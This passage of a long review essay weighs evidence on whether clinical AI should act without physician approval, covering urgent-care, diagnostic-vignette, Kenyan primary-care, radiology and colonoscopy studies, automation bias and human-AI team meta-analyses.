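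Nayak's trial supports a narrower form of autonomy, in which a clinician sets limits in advance and software acts within them, at least for tasks with clear rules and daily measurements. The patients did well without a clinician approving each new dose.

### Virtual urgent care

The essay gives more weight to a study in which software questioned real patients. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic where patients answer about 25 questions in a chat before they see a doctor by video. K Health's software then suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. The software is a set of prediction models trained on medical records and combined with rules from guidelines, not an LLM.

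Experienced physicians rated the software's initial recommendations and the doctors' final decisions. They judged 77.1% of the software's recommendations optimal and 2.8% potentially harmful, compared with 67.1% and 4.6% of the doctors' decisions. The software was better at spotting warning signs and following guidelines, while doctors were better at adapting when something new came up during the consultation.

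Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, had criticised the *JAMA* essay. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes the full reply that Emanuel and Baker-Butler sent him. They treat the urgent care study as evidence that AI alone outperforms doctors working with AI, because the doctors "had access to the AI's recommendations". But the doctors had to scroll down to see the recommendations, and nobody knows how many did. Caroline Goldzweig, one of the study's senior authors, called this its "major uncertainty", according to ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care*. If most doctors never scrolled down, the study mostly compared AI with doctors working alone.

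The ratings have weaknesses too. The raters knew which recommendations came from the software, and K Health employees took part in the rating. Shahriar notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* that more than half of the cases in which doctor and software disagreed needed a third rater, because the first two differed so much. So much disagreement over coughs and urinary infections suggests that many of these cases had no obvious right answer.

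The software also withheld its recommendations in 133 of the 639 visits with complete records, and Zeltzer and colleagues excluded those visits. Withholding recommendations when confidence is low is sensible, but it means a clinic using this software would still need a doctor for about one patient in five, even for a selected list of common complaints. Every patient in the study saw a doctor, so the study can't show how patients would have fared if the software's recommendations had taken effect directly.

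Neither this study nor Microsoft's compared AI alone with doctors who were definitely using AI. The two studies can support the claim that AI is good at certain tasks, but the claim that a human check makes its results worse needs evidence from other research.

### From written cases to real patients

The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the essay's evidence did not come from real-world medicine, so its conclusion "remains unproven". Emanuel partly agrees. He told Southwick that only a few of the studies took place in real clinical settings, which he blames on a lack of rules for approval, liability and payment. That may explain why the evidence is missing, but the conclusion still needs it. Hospitals could collect some of it without new rules by running a model on the same cases as their doctors, hiding its decisions from them, and comparing the two sets of decisions later.

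Some of the newer evidence comes from real cases. In the emergency department study by Brodeur and colleagues, the model used staff's triage notes to find the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of 76 cases. Two attending doctors did so in 55% and 50% of cases, as Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports.

A reader who commented on Prasad's post argues that the hidden preparation of cases undermines much of the essay's evidence. In most studies, an expert assembles the case and removes its errors before the model receives it. Real records are messier, and the commenter had seen one that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening. This preparation could also explain why doctors seem to add so little to AI in experiments, since they can't correct errors that someone has already removed. Wachter sees difficulty with messy cases as a limit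 of present systems, because he expects AI to learn eventually to build an accurate picture from them.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which members of the public who used LLMs did far worse than the same LLMs did when given the written case directly, and no better than a control group without LLMs. This is the most direct challenge to the idea that patients could simply consult an AI.

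Emanuel and Baker-Butler call this "just a bad study". The participants were reading about someone else's symptoms, not experiencing their own, and one described "the worst headache" of the patient's life to the AI as a "bad headache". A real patient, they argue, would have told the AI how bad it was.

They have a point, and it makes the gap between the LLMs and their users harder to interpret. But it doesn't explain as easily why the LLM users failed to beat the control group, who were also working from someone else's symptoms. Real patients may not mention what matters, either. Many don't know which details are important, as Wachter points out, and people in pain or frightened for a child may describe symptoms less well than a calm volunteer.

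A better defence is that the participants in Bean's trial steered the conversation, whereas an autonomous medical system would conduct the interview itself. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite a test of Google's AMIE with patient actors, in which expert physicians rated its questions about the main complaint favourably in 97% of cases, against 50% for doctors. For medication history, the figures were 68% and 45%. Actors can draw on a script, so this doesn't prove that AMIE would do as well with confused patients. But Breda and colleagues also found that systematic AI interviews beat user-led chats, and together these findings suggest that the result of Bean's trial depends heavily on who asks the questions. The trial is strong evidence against giving the public an ordinary chatbot in place of a doctor, but weaker evidence against a system built to take a history.

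Even an accurate system might leave patients no healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* draws this lesson from decades of efforts to improve hospital quality, in which better scores on measurable steps often did not mean better care. It cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an LLM improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed.

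A supporter of autonomy could reply that the Kenyan LLM only advised, so the trial is at least as much evidence against AI advisers as against AI that decides alone. Choosing the right diagnosis also affects the patient's health more directly than writing a good note. But Ranji's standard, whether patients get better, is the right one for a decision about patients, and neither Microsoft's test nor the urgent care study measured that.

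Emanuel answers the critics partly by pointing out that ChatGPT appeared less than four years ago and that his forecast concerns the next four, TecnoAndroid reports. Most of the studies he and his colleagues reviewed also predate or omit *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Critics who rely on the failures of older models may soon need new evidence, and anyone who wants to let the newer models treat patients alone will need it too.

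### Where there is no doctor

Some argue for letting AI decide alone because some patients can't see a doctor, or can't see one in time. For these patients, AI only needs to do better than no care, or than what they and their relatives would do by themselves, even if it is no better than a doctor. If a doctor must approve every output, the shortage of doctors also limits how many patients AI can help.

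Nori and colleagues hypothesise that diagnostic AI could improve care worldwide where health workers are scarce. Emanuel applies similar reasoning to the United States, warning in an *Atlantic* essay that ignoring the evidence on AI "could hold untold numbers of Americans back from better health" (quoted in The Blaze's *AI doesn’t know you, but a good physician does*, 2026).

This seems to be the best argument for autonomy today, because it can succeed even if AI is mediocre by a specialist's standards. It still needs evidence that AI is better than nothing, which it may not be. A patient who would have travelled to a distant hospital may stay at home because an AI said the pain was harmless. And in Bean's trial, people with an LLM did no better than people without one.

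A diagnosis also does little good where nobody can act on it. The orchestrator's 79.9% accuracy relied on visits and tests costing about $2,400 per patient at American prices. A village without a doctor probably has no MRI scanner or pathology laboratory either. Insulin dosing looks more promising in such places, if patients can get insulin and test their blood sugar.

Organisations can also abuse this argument. A clinic that dismisses its doctors can truthfully say that its patients now have no alternative to AI. A fair comparison would be between AI and the care the same money could have bought, such as more nurses or a telephone line to a doctor.

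### Wachter's "economy class"

In his book *A Giant Leap*, Wachter predicts that the best care will come from doctors aided by AI, while AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". Unlike the medical associations, he doesn't think a doctor always improves the decision. He accepts that AI will often outperform people when it has a well-prepared set of facts, and that "we doctors may sometimes get in the way".

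Wachter disagrees with Emanuel mostly about what else doctors do. He compares them to the doormen of expensive apartment buildings, who still have jobs even though people expected automatic doors to replace them, because they also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints. Doctors likewise do more than diagnose and prescribe. They break bad news and help people choose, which Wachter expects patients to keep valuing. John Whyte of the American Medical Association similarly tells Axios that people with chest pain don't want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room.

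Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. They write that doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year and that 15% to 35% of older Americans living at home are prescribed drugs considered inappropriate for their age. These figures show that ordinary care has a high error rate, but not how many of those errors an autonomous system would avoid or how many new ones it would make.

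People can do the work that Wachter values without having the final say over a diagnosis. Prasad imagines cancer care in which AI makes the medical decisions and a local oncology nurse, chosen for their bedside manner, visits patients at home. That might suit many people better than a rushed appointment with a specialist. It would also separate how much human attention patients get from how good the decisions about their treatment are, which the phrase "economy class" conflates. If Emanuel is right, patients who pay extra for a doctor with the final say could get more attention but worse diagnoses.

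## Do doctors with AI do better than AI alone?

Doctors usually do better with AI than without it. Most experiments don't test the AI alone, so it is harder to say whether doctors with AI also do better than AI by itself. Most of the experiments that do test this show no gain from adding the doctor, and some show a loss.

### The arithmetic of a human check

Emanuel's worry about doctors who spoil an accurate AI's answers can be turned into a formula for how accurate the two are together. If the AI is right with probability *p*, and the doctor corrects a share *r* of its errors and spoils a share *q* of its right answers, together they are right with probability

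*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*r*.

This is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if *p* is below *r*/(*r* + *q*).

A doctor who corrects half of the AI's errors (*r* = 0.5) and changes a tenth of its right answers to wrong ones (*q* = 0.1) raises the accuracy of a 70% model to 78%, but lowers that of a 90% model to 86%. She improves accuracy if the model is right less than about 83% of the time, and lowers it if the model is right more often. For a more careful doctor, who also corrects half of the errors but changes only 2% of the right answers, the threshold is about 96%.

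| AI alone | With a doctor who spoils 10% of right answers | With a doctor who spoils 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 83.6% |
| 90% | 86% | 93.2% |
| 99% | 89.6% | 97.5% |

So a doctor who usefully checks one model can do harm by checking its successor, even if she hasn't become any worse at her job. If she always replaces the AI's answer with her own, the pair is exactly as accurate as she is alone, however good the AI is.

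The formula treats *r* and *q* as fixed, but a better model probably makes errors that are harder to spot, and doctors may overrule it less once they trust it. The formula also gives every error the same weight, and assumes that each case has one right answer and that the doctor sees what the AI proposes.

It also assumes that the doctor has no effect on *p*, which is often false for LLMs. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes simulations with eight models on difficult published cases. Sharing a clinician's list of possible diagnoses or plan for tests with a model could make its recommendations better or worse.

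### Experiments with written cases

In the best-known early study, *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomised doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The doctors' median score was 74% without it and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the gap between doctors using it and GPT-4 alone still needs explaining.

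GPT-4 scored 92% alone and doctors using it scored 76%, more likely because many of them never got its best answer than because they turned its right answers into wrong ones. If these scores were shares of right answers, the second explanation would require the doctors to have done that to at least 17% of GPT-4's right answers. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors lacked skill and experience at prompting, and 32% of them had never used generative AI before.

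In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) followed up this explanation with the same cases and marking scheme. They gave GPT-4 long instructions so that doctors only had to paste in the case. The system produced its own diagnoses, compared them with the doctor's, listed the disagreements and criticised both. Seventy doctors took part, 39 of them still in specialist training. One group saw the AI's opinion first. The other wrote down their own answers first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

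The doctors scored 75% on average before they saw any AI output. Those who got the AI's opinion second rose to 82%, and those who got it first scored 85%. The AI alone scored 87%, according to the results section. The abstract gives 90%, which appears to be the AI's median score (89.5%), although the doctors' figures are averages.

These percentages are the share of available points earned, not the share of patients diagnosed correctly. Graders awarded up to 19 points per case, mostly for plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against each. The final diagnosis was worth only two points, so a doctor could get it completely wrong and still score 89%.

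Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI alone and the doctors who used it. But the trial could easily have missed a real gap of a few points, because the AI's score rests on 30 answers to six cases and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a ten-point difference between the two groups of doctors. The trial does show that a better way of working with the same kind of model can recover most of what the doctors in the earlier trial had lost.

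Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. It is less clear why. They may have thought harder with its help, or they may have copied more of its answers. Both raise the score when the AI is better than the doctors, but only thinking harder would protect a patient when the AI is wrong.

The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. It was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view, but in the second-opinion group it had already been given the doctor's answers. Everett and colleagues examined 58 of the cases and found that all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of second-opinion cases, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen them. A doctor who wants an independent opinion from an LLM should probably not tell it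 what she suspects.

In the second-opinion group, doctors improved their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and worsened it in 12. These numbers can't be used as *r* and *q* in the formula, because they measure changes to the doctor's first answer, whereas *r* and *q* measure changes to the AI's. They show that the AI helped the doctors, but not whether the doctors would improve on the AI's answers.

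Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RareLens*, tested a system they had built from several LLMs on 371 patients with rare diseases and 916 without. They compared it with 23 physicians from ten hospitals, who worked with and without its help. In the screening step, physicians who saw the system's output corrected 49.8% of their own errors and changed only 7.3% of their right answers to wrong ones. They caught 57% of the rare cases with its help and 37% without it, but the system alone caught 78%.

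The gap widened as the cases progressed. A rare case counted as a full success only if every stage was handled correctly, from first suspicion through diagnosis and treatment to prognosis. The system alone achieved this in 21.3% of rare cases, assisted physicians in 10.0%, and unaided physicians in 0.8%, or about three patients.

These figures call for caution because errors compound over several stages, so a moderate difference in skill produces a very large gap in the end-to-end results. The developers also ran the test themselves, on old cases. Few general physicians see enough rare diseases to be good at spotting them. The physicians also had to commit to an answer before seeing the system's. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may have anchored the physicians to their first idea, but did not measure why they fell short.

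*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises a later trial by Goh and colleagues that found the same pattern in managing patients' care as in diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer, and they did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

A *meta-analysis* averages the results of many studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published the best-known one on human-AI teams in 2024, covering 370 comparisons from many fields, mostly with AI that was not generative. They used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Teams did better than humans alone (augmentation, *g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the human and the AI (the opposite of synergy, *g* = −0.23). Emanuel and colleagues rely on meta-analyses of this kind in their *JAMA*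 essay.

In October 2026 the same three researchers released an update restricted to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It combines 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and shares almost no studies with their earlier analysis. People with AI again outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons from experiments that also tested the AI alone, the team did worse than whichever of the person or the AI performed better alone, and the gap was larger than in the earlier analysis (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). On the same assumption, the average team would score at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's scores.

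This standard is demanding because the researchers use whichever of the two did better in each experiment, and choosing the winner afterwards favours whichever was lucky. The loss also shrinks to −0.20 when they leave out eight outliers among the 54 experiments. But it remains statistically significant, and two largely separate sets of studies now have results in the same direction.

In the update, people gained most from AI that was better at the task than they were, and little from AI that was worse. Teams came closer to synergy, or achieved more of it, when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as ideas for future experiments. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the studies with divided labour may differ from the rest in other ways.

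AI agents did nearly all the work on the update, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. An auditing agent built on a different company's model agreed with 90% of the decisions on which abstracts to keep and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full papers. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30 papers. This is reassuring about the extracted numbers, but both agents may still have missed the same papers for the same reason. The search also left out preprints and anything not in English, and smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, so 0.53 may be too high.

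The average is hard for a hospital to apply, mainly because it combines many kinds of work, and results varied so much between experiments that it predicts little about any one kind. Two meta-analyses from 2026 cover only clinicians who use LLMs.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with an LLM did not consistently outperform the LLM alone in studies that tested both. The LLMs improved the quality of clinical notes, but roughly 26% to 36% of the output contained factual errors. In the three studies that measured time, the LLM made no difference on average, although the estimate was compatible with anything from saving four minutes to losing five. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

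Chen and colleagues wrote the other clinical meta-analysis. Bokov and colleagues summarise it together with Wang's and report that clinicians with LLMs did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit depended on the model, the type of case and the study design. Both meta-analyses also found substantial risks of bias, including the risk that journals publish successes more readily than failures.

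The clinical evidence supports fairly well the claim that doctors with AI do better than doctors alone, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. It gives no general reason to expect doctors with AI to do better than both doctors alone and AI alone. But the evidence is too limited and mixed to show that when an AI outperforms a doctor, adding the doctor always makes the results worse.

### Pooled answers

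There is one large study in which people and LLMs together clearly outperformed either alone. In it, nobody reviewed the AI's advice.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) is based on 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Doctors had already submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses for these cases. The researchers gave the same cases to five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. Software then translated every answer into a standard medical vocabulary, so different names for the same disease counted as one.

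To combine the lists, the researchers gave a diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. They weighted these points by how accurate the physician or LLM had been on other cases. Suppose, with equal weights, that one LLM lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, another lists bronchitis and then a clot, and a physician lists only the clot. Pneumonia and bronchitis get one point each and the clot gets two, so the clot ranks first in the combined list even though neither LLM put it first.

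Adding one physician made each of the five LLMs more accurate, and even improved the combination of all five, which had outperformed 85% of the physicians. Physicians helped because they and the LLMs made different mistakes. Individual LLMs left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and a given physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. The LLMs agreed more with one another than with physicians, especially on wrong answers, so a second LLM would be more likely than a physician to repeat the first one's mistake.

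This is good evidence that doctors know things that LLMs miss, but much weaker evidence for having a doctor approve the AI's output. The physicians answered without seeing the AI's answers, so they could neither copy its errors nor overrule it out of distrust, and a fixed rule determined how much their answers counted. A hospital that copied this method exactly would get a diagnosis that no person had chosen. Zöller and colleagues suggest showing the pooled answer to the responsible physician as a recommendation, but they did not test this, and the physician could still replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

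The gain may also be smaller with current models. All five LLMs are now old, and the best of them gained the least from adding a physician. Zöller and colleagues think the improvement is probably an upper limit, partly because the platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over very common or very rare ones. Two of the authors co-founded the platform and have a financial interest in it.

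### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Written cases can't show whether patients benefit. The best evidence on that comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then practise under supervision for a year, provide most of the care.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs GPT-4o in the background while the clinical officer fills in the patient's record. It checks the notes whenever the officer moves on from an important field. A green tick means it found no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer may open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that the officer must read and acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still makes the decision. In an earlier version, staff had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

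*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians who read a selection of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits. The clinicians also seem to have learned from it, since the share of visits in which their first entries set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

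Several of the authors work for Penda or OpenAI, which makes the model. The raters counted errors from the written record, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller records, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. When staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

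Penda's clinics then hosted the randomised trial that Ranji cites. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

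The raw figures slightly favour the control group, but one clinic supplied 1,088 of the AI group's patients and only 401 of the control group's. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher). The trial therefore did not show a benefit, but it did not rule out a worthwhile one. According to the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), many patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does. Detecting a modest effect on rare outcomes such as death or hospital admission might take more than 100,000 patients.

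Experts who did not know which group a record came from gave higher ratings to records written with AI. But antibiotic use was no more accurate, and officers with the tool identified slightly fewer patients as at risk of diabetes. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, and the model cost about four US cents per patient.

An average effect this small can include visits where the tool made a large difference. Njeri, who uses the tool, told Michigan Public (2026) that it helped her catch a child's condition she would have missed "on any other day". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery.

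Neither Kenyan study tested the AI alone, so they can measure augmentation but not synergy. The randomised trial does contain a hint, because an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The panel considered 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Sivanathan and colleagues cite harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters in these clinics, and the panel's figure may be lower because it reviewed only red alerts. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

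The officers seem to have left a lot of good advice unused. Letting the software act by itself would often not solve this, because a red alert often calls for something software can't do. For example, Penda set the tool to give a red alert when vital signs are missing, and somebody still has to take the patient's temperature.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the studies making different comparisons. The Kenyan studies compared clinicians who had AI with clinicians who didn't. *RareLens* also tested the system alone. A tool could easily reduce clinicians' errors in Nairobi and still do better alone than with clinicians on written cases.

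The gap in skill between the doctor and the AI also matters. When the AI is much better at a task, as it was at spotting rare diseases, the doctor improves mainly by following it, and she is usually wrong when she doesn't. Zöller's physicians were closer to the LLMs in accuracy, and their mistakes differed enough from the LLMs' that combining their diagnoses helped.

Written cases also put doctors at a disadvantage, because they get only the same text as the AI. On a ward, they could notice a dialysis catheter or ask how quickly a headache came on. Missing such information lowers *r* in the formula. But real work also brings interruptions, fatigue and a queue of other patients, which could lower *r* or raise *q*. Nobody can yet say which effect is larger, because the studies with real patients have not compared AI alone with doctors known to have used its advice.

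Finally, the studies divide the work in different ways, and the formula covers only the one in which the doctor reviews every answer. Suppose that an AI's confidence is high in 80% of cases, of which it gets 95% right, and low in the other 20%, of which it gets half right. Alone, it is right 86% of the time. If the doctor who corrects half of its errors and spoils a tenth of its right answers checks every case, accuracy falls to 84.4%. If she checks only the low-confidence cases, accuracy rises to 90%, and she reads a fifth as many cases.

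The doctor and the AI are the same in both arrangements, so an experiment that tests only one way of combining them can't show whether adding the doctor improves on the AI alone. But the better arrangement depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, and the headache simulations give some reason to doubt that it is.

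## Can clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

In experiments, clinicians catch some of the AI's mistakes and accept many others, including some they would probably have avoided working alone.

### How automation bias works

In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, Van Zyl (2026) names the two kinds of error that automation bias causes. One is an error of *commission*, such as when a nurse sees a dialysis catheter but gives fluids because of a false sepsis alert. The other is an error of *omission*, such as when a radiologist overlooks a small tumour because the software marked nothing. Omission errors are harder to trace because there is no recommendation to question afterwards.

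Relying on a tool is often sensible. If it is right 98 times in 100, nearly every check confirms its output and takes time from other patients. But the clinician usually can't tell which two outputs are wrong.

Workload makes this worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research in which people were especially likely to skip verification when they had a lot to keep in mind. It also argues that an LLM's fluent explanations make its advice more credible. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on diagnosis, found no study that tested this claim directly. A doctor at NYU Langone, a New York health system trying out AI-drafted notes, gave the simpler reason that, for people doing many things at once, "it is easy to just copy and paste" (*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, Becker's Hospital Review).

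Some outputs also take much longer to check than others. A radiologist can check an AI's mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, but checking an LLM's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests this may explain why AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the idea.

People defer to human advisers too. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

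### Wrong marks and missing marks

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists also saw ratings that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen these ratings. The first ten were all correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

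| Radiologists | Correct when the "AI" was right | Correct when the "AI" was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had advice in both columns, so the drop measures how much worse they did with bad advice than with good advice. It probably overstates how much worse they did with bad advice than they would have done without AI.

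Sánchez points out that the AI's error rate was also far higher than that of tools in clinical use. This raises the total number of mistakes, but it may not raise the share of AI errors that radiologists accept, because people who see an error in every third or fourth case may be more likely to become suspicious than people who see one a month.

According to Sánchez, a study of omission errors had ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examine 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, so they overlooked cancers they could find by themselves. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test.

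In routine screening, AI may help radiologists find more cancers than it leads them to overlook. Sánchez also reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Cancers that surfaced before the next screening round were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without it). They should have been more common if radiologists had been overlooking many more cancers because the AI gave no warning.

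Experience seems to protect scan readers from the AI's mistakes, but how much varies widely between studies. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI's marks were false, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the marks but only 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. In Dratsch's study, though, the most experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong. Each of these groups was very small, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its senior staff won't be misled.

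### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

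Physicians given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the whole gap came from the three cases with planted errors, the physicians given flawed advice lost about 28 points on each of those cases. The advice was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

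The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, and it had no group without AI. It does show that physicians were still quite vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training.

Many developers now have LLMs cite their sources, partly so that users can check the answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how physicians use such citations. Their system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then gives an answer and cites the passages it relied on. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own answer.

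Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The published counts also make it possible to work out what happened when CORA was wrong:

| CORA's answer | Physician's first answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 31 |
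| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of them, about a third. In nearly half of the 92, the physicians had also got the question wrong, so they couldn't have caught the error from their own knowledge. In another 17, they had the right answer but gave it up. Since they also rejected some of CORA's right answers, they finished below its accuracy, which works out at 87.5%.

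Physicians were more likely to abandon a correct answer when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong one. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question. They also cite earlier research in which people trusted an LLM's answers more when it gave citations, even randomly chosen ones.

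These percentages come from 48 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the citations. A physician who is unsure of her answer may be more likely both to see support in a passage and to change her mind, so the citation may not have caused the change. Citations were also useful overall. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, she adopted its answer in 76.9% of cases if she saw a supporting citation and in 34% if she didn't. A hospital that removed the citations might well lose more corrections than it gained.

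### When errors are rare

The AI's mistakes misled clinicians less often in a trial with a more realistic error rate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists read samples with and without an AI tool. The tool was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and in 12 of those 120 a pathologist made the diagnosis worse by adopting its wrong answer. That share, 10%, is far below the share in the mammography and dermatology experiments. Pathologists improved their diagnosis more often than they made it worse.

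Part of the difference may be that pathologists can check the tool against the tissue in front of them, while the physicians in the dermatology study had only a written question and the passages CORA selected.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also provides some evidence from real consultations. Some doctors received material that a chatbot had prepared before the visit, and in an analysis their notes were barely distinguishable from those of doctors who received none. This suggests that they weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they noticed its mistakes.

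### Does AI erode clinicians' skill?

A doctor who catches many errors today may catch fewer after years of using the tool. Van Zyl describes the suspected cause as *cognitive offloading*, in which people rely on a tool to remember and reason, and so miss the effort that builds and maintains expertise. Trainees may be worse off than experienced staff because they might never acquire the skill. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* raises the same concern, but the warnings it cites about trainees accepting fluent answers too early come from opinion papers and surveys.

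The most direct evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI detection tool. Sánchez reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after.

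The study's design is too weak to support Van Zyl's description of it as the clearest real-world demonstration that continuous AI support can weaken doctors' unaided performance. It was observational, and the two periods it compared involved different patients at different times of year. The doctors may also have become less careful rather than less skilled, if they had got used to software monitoring the screen as well. Less care would still be bad for patients, but it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

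A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

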